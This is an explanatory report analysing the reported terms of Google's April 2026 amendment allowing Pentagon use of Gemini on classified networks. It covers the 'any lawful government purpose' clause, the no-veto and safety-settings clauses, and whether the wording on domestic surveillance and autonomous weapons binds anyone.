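# The terms of Google's April 2026 agreement on classified Pentagon use of Gemini

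## What did Google and the Pentagon sign, and how is the wording known?

On Monday 27 April 2026, Google and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) amended an existing contract to let the military use Google's Gemini AI models on classified networks. Neither side has published the amendment. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from a few clauses that The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported the next day from a single source. The clauses concern how far a company can limit a military's use of its AI. Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had broken down over the same issue two months earlier.

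Gemini is a family of large language models built by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. These programs learn patterns from large amounts of text and other data, then produce answers, summaries, computer code or plans in response to written requests. The public mostly uses Gemini as a chatbot, but customers can also connect their own software to the models. The same general-purpose model can draft a travel memo, summarize intelligence reports or help rank possible targets, so the terms of use matter a great deal in any military contract.

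A classified network is a government computer system for secret information, closed to anyone without a security clearance and a need to know. Reuters lists mission planning and weapons targeting among the uses of these networks. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 is the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), which could not define Level 7. The Pentagon wants commercial AI on both Levels 6 and 7.

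### The 2025 contracts and GenAI.mil

The contract behind the agreement probably dates from July 2025. On 14 July, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon, announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. CDAO (2025) described the purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows", meaning sequences of tasks that an AI system carries out with some independence. The office did not specify the missions, as Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, but the department had already expressed interest in using AI for purposes including intelligence analysis and logistics.

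The $200 million that news reports routinely give as the value of Google's contract is the most the Pentagon could spend. It initially committed $1,999,998, about 1% of that, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, an entry in a database of federal contracts. The entry gives an estimated completion date of July 2026 but an end date of 14 July 2027. It also shows that the contract is an "other transaction agreement" for a prototype, a form that Congress created so that agencies could buy new technology outside most of the standard procurement rules. The parties to such an agreement have unusual freedom to write their own terms, so anyone trying to fill the gaps in the reported text can't assume that the usual government contract clauses apply.

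Google promised the Pentagon access to its AI chips, its Agentspace software and its data centers across the continental United States in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), a post by a vice president at Google Public Sector, the unit that sells to US government bodies. The post also mentions that Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that can run cut off from the internet, had recently received Level 6 authorization, in addition to an earlier authorization for top secret data. Google therefore had a cloud fit for secret data nine months before the April 2026 agreement, which added terms for using Gemini in classified work.

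Meanwhile, Gemini spread through the unclassified side of the department. On 9 December 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced that Gemini for Government, its package of models and tools for public agencies, would be the first product on GenAI.mil, a new internal portal for 3 million civilian and military personnel. The portal runs at Level 5. A later addition, Agent Designer, lets staff with no programming experience build AI agents by describing what they want done in ordinary language (Urwin, 2026, *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*). The Pentagon counted 1.3 million users in GenAI.mil's first five months. Officials had said that models from the other three companies would soon join Gemini on the portal, but it was the only model there for almost nine months. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026, Vincent reports, and Claude has not been added.

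### The signing

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to put their models on classified networks without the restrictions that ordinary customers face. xAI and OpenAI reached deals in February. Anthropic insisted on contractual limits, so the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security.

The Information reported on Google's talks with the Pentagon while they were still under way, citing two people with direct knowledge of them. One said that the parties were discussing "all lawful uses" and that Google had proposed extra language to bar two uses of its AI, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (targeting included), where people lacked "appropriate" oversight and control. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. The report suggests that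 the final text's sentence on surveillance and weapons began as a Google request, and that the request already contained the vague word "appropriate", rather than the Pentagon adding it later.

Google and the Pentagon signed at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to one person cited in Bloomberg Law's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That day, more than 600 Google employees sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to refuse classified work. The Information reported the signed deal on 28 April, and by that afternoon a Pentagon official had confirmed to Bloomberg that an agreement existed.

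Google also confirmed the agreement but gave few details. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon and that the deal included API access. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Google described this to Reuters as access to its "commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", under "industry-standard practices and terms". The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) has the fullest version of the statement, in which Google lists the areas where it applies its expertise for government agencies: logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure. The list covers classified and unclassified projects together. It does not include mission planning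 or targeting, but the statement does not present the list as a limit on what the Pentagon may do.

An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said Google had never clearly told employees that it was negotiating the deal or had signed it. The researcher said the closest it came was an internal memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships, which did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

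Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was the first named government official to comment, confirming to CNBC that the department was expanding its use of Gemini. According to TechRadar's summary of the CNBC report, an unnamed source said that this meant classified projects. The War Department officially confirmed the classified use on 1 May in a press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. It named eight companies whose AI the department would deploy on its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first version that morning listed seven companies and that Oracle was added within hours.

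The Washington Examiner took the Google entry to be the deal from earlier that week, which is almost certainly right. The release did not reproduce any contract text, but it described the technology as being for "lawful operational use". Soon afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called the eight deals a statement by the companies that they support the armed services "for all lawful use cases", according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026).

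### Which contract did Google amend?

Reports disagree about the older contract. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) identifies it as the $200 million contract and adds that Gemini was already running under it on unclassified systems, including GenAI.mil. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which summarizes The Information, a Google Public Sector spokesperson describes the deal as an extension of a November agreement. An early version of the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post attributes a similar remark to a spokesperson for the same unit, who said the new agreement amends the "existing contract" but gave no month. 9to5Google also refers to a single existing deal, covering unclassified data.

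The July 2025 contract is the more likely answer. The best evidence is documents that a news organization later obtained from the Pentagon in court. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the classified deals with Google, OpenAI and xAI as follow-ups to the July 2025 contracts that applied the tools already under development to classified networks. OpenAI's classified deal, the only one of the three in the released documents, is a later version of its July 2025 contract. The Pentagon announced the Google and OpenAI awards on the same day with the same ceiling and wanted the same extension from both companies, so it probably handled Google's paperwork the same way. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*, published around the time GenAI.mil launched, also traces the portal to the July 2025 contract.

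The spokesperson may have meant a November 2025 revision of the July contract, since the prototype contracts went through several versions, with new deliverables added. The timing would fit a revision that prepared for the launch of GenAI.mil a few weeks later. Alternatively, Google and the Pentagon may have signed a separate agreement for the portal that month, which the April document amends. The HigherGov entry was last updated in August 2025, so it can't be used to tell which happened. Only The Decoder gives the month, and it was working from another outlet's article. A November revision of the July contract would make both reports correct and seems the most probable reading.

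If the agreement amends the July contract, it is presumably subject to that contract's $200 million ceiling and July 2027 end date, unless the parties changed them. An amendment to either contract would normally change only what it mentions and leave the rest in force. The clauses reported in the press are therefore parts of a document that modifies a longer one, and a definition or limit elsewhere in either document could widen or narrow them.

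### The reported clauses and their sourcing

The Information attributed its account of the signed text to one person familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the account the same day and said it "could not verify the report". Dozens of later articles repeat the clauses, but nearly all trace back to that one person, so the amount of coverage can make the wording look better confirmed than it is.

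The permission for lawful use is the only term that other sources confirmed. The New York Times attributed it to "people with knowledge of the deal", according to GigaLaw's digest of the report, *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*. A source confirmed "all lawful use" to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). An official in Michael's office told the Washington Examiner that the signed agreement includes the "lawful use" language.

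The table sets out each reported term under the name it has in later sections.

| Term | What it reportedly provides | Quoted or paraphrased | Who reported it | Confirmed by anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful-purpose clause | The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" | Short quotation | The Information; The New York Times, with "governmental" | Yes, in substance: a Pentagon official (Washington Examiner) and a separate source (Axios) |
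| Surveillance and weapons sentence | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, target selection included, are two things the AI System "is not intended for, and should not be used for" unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control" | Quoted as a sentence | The Information | Not the wording. Google's public statement comes close to it |
| No-veto clause | The agreement gives no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" | Quoted | The Information | No |
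| Safety-settings clause | Google must help adjust its AI safety settings and filters when the government asks | Paraphrased only | The Information | No |
| API access | The Pentagon gets API access to Google's commercial models, including on Google infrastructure | Google's description | Bloomberg Law and Reuters | Google itself is the source |

The mismatch between "government" and "governmental" probably makes no legal difference, but it shows that at least one of the two newsrooms did not print the contract's exact words. A source may have been speaking from memory, or someone may have miscopied the text. An argument that depends on a single word of the reported text is therefore weaker than it looks. Secondhand reporting also changes the wording. The Decoder puts a shortened form of the surveillance and weapons sentence in quotation marks, leaving out "and should not be used for", and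 a few lines later gives a lawyer's opinion on the phrase with those words included. The wording in the table follows the Reuters versions, which are the fullest.

Some details suggest that The Information's source was reading from the document or showing it to a reporter. The quoted passages read like a contract, and they capitalize "AI System", "Agreement" and "Government". Drafters usually capitalize terms they have defined. If that is the reason here, the agreement or its parent contract contains a definition of "AI System" that nobody outside has seen. That definition would determine whether the sentence on surveillance and weapons covers only the Gemini models or also the software the Pentagon builds around them.

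The surveillance and weapons sentence also has some indirect support. The Information's report on the talks had described very similar language as a Google proposal. After the signing, Google's public statement committed the company to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". This nearly matches the reported sentence but omits "and control" and the mention of target selection. Google presented it as the company's position, not as a quotation from the contract, so it makes the reported sentence more believable but doesn't confirm any of its wording.

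The quoted wording of the no-veto clause comes only from the one source. It denies "any right" of control or veto but doesn't name Google. Reporters' paraphrases identify Google as the party without a veto, and it is hard to see who else the clause could apply to.

The safety-settings clause has the least evidence behind it of the four that The Information reported, and nobody has published a direct quotation from it. Reuters reports that the agreement requires Google to help adjust its settings and filters. Axios, which had its own source on lawful use, credits this part to The Information. The paraphrase doesn't show whether the contract's verb is "assist", "adjust" or "remove", or whether any condition is attached to the government's request, and either could matter a great deal.

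Google did not challenge the reported wording in its replies to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Washington Examiner on 28 April. This is weak evidence that the wording is accurate. Google was facing a staff revolt, so it had good reason to correct a report that made its contract look worse than it was. But it might have left an inaccurate report uncorrected because the contract limits what it may disclose, or because a partial correction would invite demands for the full text.

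### Attempts to obtain the full text

On 6 July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts and a member of the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to request the full language of the deals with all eight companies from the 1 May announcement, along with any changes proposed during the negotiations (Warren 2026). She asked whether the terms are the same for all eight and, if not, why. She also asked what safeguards the Pentagon accepted on domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and whether it offered any of the eight narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic. Warren complained that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts' substance beyond the phrase about lawful operational use.

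Warren asked for answers by 20 July, in unclassified form as far as practicable. A parallel letter urged Google and six of the other companies to publish their full contracts, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). OpenAI, the eighth company, had received a letter from Warren in March. Any reply from the Pentagon or Google does not seem to have made the agreement's text public, since journalists were still waiting in September for a court case to produce it.

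The most productive attempt so far to obtain the records is a lawsuit The Intercept filed, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that entitles the public to request federal records. By early September 2026, The Intercept had obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. The pages cover the July 2025 deals and some later amendments.

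According to the pages, Google agreed to build prototypes meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", wording that appears in all four contracts. It also agreed to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day, to brief officials on "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", and to lead seminars on responsible AI. All four companies were to forecast the risks of their own products and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, where participants play through a simulated scenario.

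The Pentagon could also give the companies test datasets for military uses and briefings on operational missions and threats. One stated aim was to refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". The phrase "autonomous systems" covers much besides weapons and also appears in Anthropic's contract, so it is weak evidence that Google agreed to work on weapons. But if the April agreement amends this contract, it adds the reported sentence on autonomous weapons to a contract that already anticipated work on autonomous systems.

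The pages do not include the agreement itself. The request covered it, but the government had not yet handed it over. The release contained only one contract for classified deployment, OpenAI's, and The Intercept was still awaiting the equivalent documents for the other companies. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 has a section headed "System Oversight", which is entirely redacted. The Intercept found no such section in any of the documents on Google or xAI, but those documents did not include Google's classified amendment, so its terms on oversight, if it has any, remain unknown.

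Google's amendment does not appear to have been released by early December 2026. If it is released, it will need checking. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), published by The Intercept, recounts that the Pentagon later dismissed as a draft one of the OpenAI papers it had released, even though the government's own lawyer had already confirmed that paper as the executed contract.

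## What does "any lawful government purpose" allow?

Companies that sell access to AI models usually attach an acceptable-use policy, which prohibits crimes and some legal uses the company doesn't want to support. The lawful-purpose clause instead lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for anything the government may lawfully do, even if Google prohibits that use for its other customers. The sentence on surveillance and weapons may add two exceptions, if it binds the Pentagon at all.

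Suppose a military intelligence analyst has phone location records and travel bookings that the Pentagon bought from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The analyst asks Gemini to list everyone who visited a certain mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York. A commercial policy against tracking people without their consent would bar the request. Under the lawful-purpose clause, the request only has to be legal, and government lawyers can argue that it is.

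Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, used almost the same example in comments on OpenAI's contract, which the AI writer Zvi quotes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026). Carson explained that intelligence agencies don't regard analyzing commercially purchased data as "surveillance", and that current law lets them do it with Americans' data. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report. Zvi, relying partly on private sources, writes that the Pentagon's insistence on analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans was also a sticking point in the last days of its talks with Anthropic.

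The clause covers what the Pentagon may ask Gemini to do, but the model might still refuse because of its training or filters placed around it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, addressed both permitted uses and refusals in a draft contract clause of March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contained a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and a separate ban on refusals based on a supplier's "discretionary policies". The safety-settings clause is the only reported term in Google's agreement that deals with refusals.

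### The January 2026 memorandum

The Pentagon's demand for this kind of wording goes back to 9 January 2026, when Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum. He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He also directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. Google signed 108 days after the memorandum, about ten weeks before that deadline.

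Defense One (2026) attributed this task to the under secretary for research and engineering, but the memorandum gives it to the acquisition office. More usefully, Defense One reads the memorandum as requiring a use of AI to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, with no higher standard for machines. The law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2026) quoted a blunter statement from Hegseth's speech on 12 January: "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

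The memorandum did not include the contract language, and the blog noted that the Pentagon had not yet released any. So it isn't clear whether the reported words in Google's agreement come from a Pentagon template or are a negotiated variant. "Any lawful government purpose" is closer to the GSA draft than to Hegseth's "any lawful use". That could be a coincidence, or drafters in different agencies could have been copying from each other. Google probably had little room to bargain over the substance. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms.

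The wording matters much more on classified networks than it did on GenAI.mil. One source told Axios (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*) that the requirement was hardly relevant to unclassified work, where people would mostly be making PowerPoint slides a bit faster.

The government has since moved away from the phrase in civilian contracting. After suppliers objected, GSA published a revised draft clause in June that limits the government's license to the purposes and scope of work defined in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision does not apply to the Pentagon's contracts, but it shows that a government buyer can manage with a narrower license.

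### Who decides whether a use is lawful?

In practice, the government's own lawyers decide what counts as lawful. A commander planning an operation consults judge advocates, the military's uniformed lawyers. Harder or newer questions go to the Pentagon's general counsel, and some go on to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department whose legal opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. None of these lawyers answers to Google. Courts can overrule them, but only when somebody brings a case that a judge can hear.

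Cases about national security often fail before a judge reaches the merits, for reasons a former CIA lawyer lists in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*. A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury of their own, and there may be no such injury until an attack has taken place. The claim must also be ripe, meaning the dispute can't be purely hypothetical. Judges may decline to rule on war powers at all, treating them as a political question for the president and Congress. Secrecy is a further obstacle, because people who don't know that an AI system sifted through their records have no reason to sue.

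Because few cases reach a ruling, there is little case law, so not much in this area is clearly illegal. The former CIA lawyer concludes that a use that is only *arguably* illegal does not breach a lawful-purpose clause. In one deliberately extreme example, the Pentagon would station autonomous drones in every country, with orders to attack that country's leader if the system judged this to be in the US interest. The lawyer thinks this should be illegal, but that the Pentagon would have a colorable argument (one plausible enough to put to a court) that it isn't.

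Google's clause reportedly permits "lawful" purposes, which seems narrower than purposes the government believes to be lawful. If a court later held a use illegal, the clause would never have permitted it, even if the government's lawyers had sincerely believed it was legal. But Google would first have to find out about the use and then persuade a judge. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University Law School who specializes in government procurement, describes the government as "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the supplier's recourse as a dispute process that ends months or years after the contested use.

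The word "lawful" also adds very little to the Pentagon's existing duties, because the Constitution and statutes already bind it. At most, the clause makes an illegal act a breach of contract as well, which might give Google its own claim.

### The boat strikes as a test case

Since September 2025, US forces have been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the Trump administration says carry drugs. A strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). By early December, the campaign had killed at least 248 (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people*). The administration calls its targets "narcoterrorists" and treats the strikes as lawful. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) set out the reasoning in a September 2025 memo,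 which the administration has fought in court to keep secret.

Many outside lawyers think the strikes are plainly illegal. *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* (Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara, 2026) calls them an unlawful expansion of military force into law enforcement. *The Boat Strikes Aren’t Part of a War. They’re Murder* (Harrison, 2026) goes further and accuses the president of directing summary executions. In *On the Gaiser Nomination*, the military-law specialists Fidell and Lepper (2026) oppose T. Elliot Gaiser's nomination as a judge. They identify Gaiser, who has headed OLC, as the administration's chief source of legal advice justifying both the strikes and the Iran war.

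A lawsuit over the memo has revealed part of how the Pentagon decides what is lawful. The American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 September 2026, federal judge Paul Engelmayer found strong evidence that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes (quoted in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026). ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's general counsel attested that the memo is kept in a secure facility in the counsel's office. It also reports Engelmayer's observation that a commander could follow the memo's guidance without seeing it if someone had passed on the essential conclusions.

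Engelmayer rejected two of the government's grounds for secrecy, left open a third that protects advice to the president, and ordered the government to hand over the memo for private review. In late October, a further order gave the government 14 days to tell the court who had consulted the memo, when and why, according to *U.S. Judge Demands Identification of Those with Access to Military Strike Justification* (Ramirez, 2026). A year into the campaign, the court was still deciding who may read the memo's legal argument, and even a complete win for the plaintiffs would not decide whether that argument is correct.

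Gemini is not known to have been used in the strikes. But if the Pentagon used it on a classified network to identify suspicious boats from sensor data and Google objected, the Pentagon could cite the OLC memo as proof that the purpose was lawful. Google might not be allowed to read the memo, and it would have no court ruling to cite in response. An ordinary use restriction, such as a ban on using Gemini to select targets for lethal force, would have put Google in a much better position, because the dispute would have been about what the model was used for rather than whether the whole campaign was legal.

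### Does "lawful" follow later changes in law and policy?

"Any lawful government purpose" almost certainly refers to the law at the time of use, because nothing in the reported clause ties it to the law on the day of signing. OpenAI maintained that its own contract, which names particular laws and policies, locks in the versions in force when it was signed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts that this appears to be wrong. Google's reported clause names no laws, so there is even less basis for reading it that way.

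A new law can also narrow what the clause permits. If Congress banned agencies from buying location data, the clause would no longer cover the Tulsa request, even without renegotiation. But Congress was "far from passing" any limits on military AI in the week Google signed, Axios reported.

The executive branch can change its own rules much faster. In June 2026, less than three months after the signing, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required a review every year. It also ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems and rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject, along with the associated guidance. Within the Pentagon, Hegseth's January memorandum had already created a "Barrier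 Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

It's also unclear whether a use that breaks internal Pentagon policy would be "unlawful" under the clause. Google could argue that it would, because military personnel have to follow Pentagon directives. The Pentagon could reply that directives are management policy and that "lawful" refers to statutes, treaties and the Constitution. I expect this matters less than it seems, because the Pentagon can usually waive or rewrite its directives.

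### Does "government purpose" reach beyond the Pentagon?

"Government" is a broader word than "military" or "department". Even if the clause covers only the Pentagon's missions, it includes a lot of intelligence work, because the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency are part of the Pentagon. Another term of the agreement could exclude these agencies, but nobody has reported one.

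The reported wording seems to go further by letting the Pentagon use the AI for any lawful *government* purpose, which suggests that Pentagon staff could run Gemini on behalf of another agency. The former CIA lawyer's examples include a system that would build profiles of undocumented immigrants from commercial databases and drone footage to help deport them. Deportation is the job of the Department of Homeland Security, but it is a government purpose. The lawyer doubts that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, clearly rules out such a system.

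It is more doubtful whether the agreement lets staff at other agencies use Gemini themselves, because the contract is with the Pentagon and the reported clause describes what the Pentagon may do. A definition of "Government" could settle this. The GSA draft defined it as any entity entitled to buy through GSA, which covers far more than one department. Google's agreement may well define the word too, since the no-veto clause capitalizes it.

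In the June memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" for shared work within 120 days. A presidential memorandum can't enlarge Google's license by itself, but this one gives the Pentagon a reason to read the license broadly or ask Google for a broader one.

### Should the law be the only limit?

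The Pentagon's case for the clause is partly practical. Officials told Axios that the military could not work with a supplier if it had to litigate individual uses, before or after the fact. A company seldom knows the intelligence behind an operation, and an argument in the middle of one could get people killed. The case is also about authority, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Google. An outside critic made a version of this argument in Tech Policy Press, warning against "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate to public institutions on basic questions of privacy and national security. The Pentagon has also said that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

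This is a good argument against letting a supplier approve missions one at a time. It is much weaker against a fixed exclusion that both sides agree on before delivery, because the supplier then has far fewer individual operations to rule on. The critic of reverse regulation concedes that such use restrictions are legal and common. According to Zvi, an explicit "all lawful use" clause is unusual in a defense contract.

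The main objection to the clause is that existing law was not written for AI. The former CIA lawyer points out that only a few statutes limit which weapons the military may use, such as a 1991 act on chemical and biological weapons, and that none of them is relevant to AI. The surveillance statutes were likewise "written for different problems". For a long time, practical limits restricted some surveillance that the law did not. An agency could buy location data on millions of people, but it couldn't hire enough analysts to study it all. Carson expects large language models to "turbocharge" this kind of analysis. Congress never decided that the government should have this power, yet the clause lets the government use Gemini for such analysis until Congress or a court forbids it.

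Existing law may be stricter than this suggests. Toh and Ayoub argue that large-scale AI analysis of Americans' sensitive data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, and that automating lethal targeting without enough human oversight may violate the laws of war. If they are right, the clause already excludes some of the uses that worry critics most, but this would limit the Pentagon in practice only if its lawyers accepted that reading or a court imposed it.

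Tillipman objects to settling such questions in procurement deals, which she calls "regulation by contract". Her article appeared seven weeks before Google signed and dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI. Statutes come out of public debate, apply to everyone and last until a legislature changes them, whereas a contract binds only its parties, who can rewrite it whenever they like. OpenAI's chief executive announced new surveillance terms on social media within days of signing, after a public backlash. Other transaction agreements, such as Google's 2025 contract, make the problem worse because they come with few default safeguards. Once the Pentagon insists on "any lawful use" as the starting point, a company has to justify each safeguard as an exception.

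Tillipman's criticism applies to company red lines as much as to the Pentagon's clause, since neither has been through a legislature. It applies especially to Google's agreement, because OpenAI at least published some of the wording of its own. A lawful-purpose clause doesn't solve the problem by deferring to public law, because there is hardly any public law on many of the questions that AI raises. The government's own lawyers answer those questions, and Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer them instead.

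## Does the contract prohibit domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons?

The contract probably doesn't prohibit domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. As reported, the relevant sentence expresses a shared view that Gemini shouldn't be used for either, at least without human supervision. It doesn't clearly oblige the Pentagon to avoid these uses, and on one plausible reading, it doesn't describe domestic mass surveillance as undesirable if people oversee it.

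In the Reuters version, the sentence begins with "the parties agree" and lists two things the AI System "is not intended for, and should not be used for". These are "domestic mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons (including target selection)", joined by "or". The sentence ends with a qualifier, "without appropriate human oversight and control".

### What each phrase does

With the words "the parties agree", the sentence records the Pentagon's view of Google's product as well as Google's own. But agreeing that something is true doesn't create a duty, as agreeing to do something does. A tenant who agrees in a lease to insure a warehouse has to insure it, while a clause in which the parties agree that the warehouse has 40,000 square feet doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

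"Is not intended for" describes the product's purpose and makes no promise about what the Pentagon will do. Software licenses have long contained similar language, for example that a program is not intended for running nuclear plants or air traffic control. This language mostly protects the supplier, which can say it never offered the product for that job if the customer uses it anyway and something fails. If Gemini wrongly put a school on a target list, the phrase might help Google defend itself against a claim over a faulty product, but it wouldn't have helped Google keep Gemini out of targeting. Howard and Versweyveld similarly read a sentence in OpenAI's contract, which describes the Pentagon's testing rules for autonomous systems, as a statement of fact that creates no duty for either party.

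The only phrase about conduct, "should not be used for," is in the passive voice, so it doesn't identify who should refrain. The Pentagon is the obvious candidate, but the phrase doesn't specify whether the Pentagon should also stop its contractors or partner agencies from using Gemini in these ways.

The phrase "(including target selection)" could be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, it covers only the choice of targets by an autonomous weapon. On the wide reading, it also covers an officer who asks Gemini for a list of targets and then orders a strike by ordinary aircraft. The military already uses language models in roughly this way. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Maven Smart System, a military software platform made by Palantir. Even on the wide reading, the Pentagon could say that the officer's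 review of the list meets the condition about human oversight.

"Used for" is also vague about building weapons. An engineer who has Gemini write targeting software for a drone is arguably using it "for" an autonomous weapon, even if Gemini never runs on the drone. But the Pentagon could again argue that this use has human oversight, because the engineer oversees what Gemini writes. The reported text doesn't specify whether people must oversee Gemini's work or the finished weapon.

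### "Should not" and "shall not"

Contract drafters use "shall", "must" or "will" to impose a duty, "may" to give permission and "should" to recommend. If a contract provides that a supplier "shall not" store data abroad, a supplier that does so has broken the contract, and the customer can seek a remedy. If the wording is "should not", the supplier has probably only ignored a recommendation.

*Part 2* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying goods and services, defines both words. "Shall" denotes "the imperative", and "should" means "an expected course of action or policy" that people are to follow "unless inappropriate for a particular circumstance". The government is overhauling the regulation, but the Department of Energy's *Part 2* (2026), a January version of the new text, has the same definitions.

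This "should" is a bit stronger than plain advice, because it sets a default and allows departures only for a reason. Applied to Google's agreement, it would mean that the Pentagon is expected to keep Gemini out of the two named uses unless doing so would be inappropriate in the circumstances. The definition has no test for what is inappropriate, so in practice the Pentagon would decide. A commander whose base was under attack by a drone swarm, for example, could easily justify an exception.

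The Federal Acquisition Regulation probably doesn't govern the agreement, though. The agreement most likely amends Google's July 2025 contract, an other transaction agreement, and Tillipman explains that the regulation doesn't cover such agreements. The definitions in Part 2 apply to the regulation's own text, and they apply to a contract only if the contract incorporates them. Google and the Pentagon could have incorporated them, but nobody has reported that they did. The definitions might apply if the agreement instead amends a separate contract from November 2025 and the Pentagon awarded that one under the ordinary rules.

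The answer probably makes little difference, because without a definition in the contract, a court would start from the ordinary meaning of "should", which is at least as weak as the regulation's. The court could also treat the regulation as evidence of how people in this field use the word. Lawyers who negotiate with the Pentagon know the difference between "shall" and "should", so it would be hard to argue that the choice of "should" was a mistake.

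The Pentagon had also accepted the stronger verb from OpenAI, which announced amended terms eight weeks before Google signed. Under those terms, OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The amendment came after Hegseth's January memorandum, so the memorandum can't have ruled out every binding verb. If the reported text is accurate, Google and the Pentagon did not use "shall not", although they could have.

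### Does the sentence create an enforceable duty?

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer and researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the contract prohibits neither use. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Bullock's post on X: "'Should not' imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon." According to The Decoder, Bullock told The Information that the phrase means the two uses would be unwelcome, but that the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead. Bullock also pointed out that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances. The lawful-purpose clause therefore doesn't reliably exclude them either.

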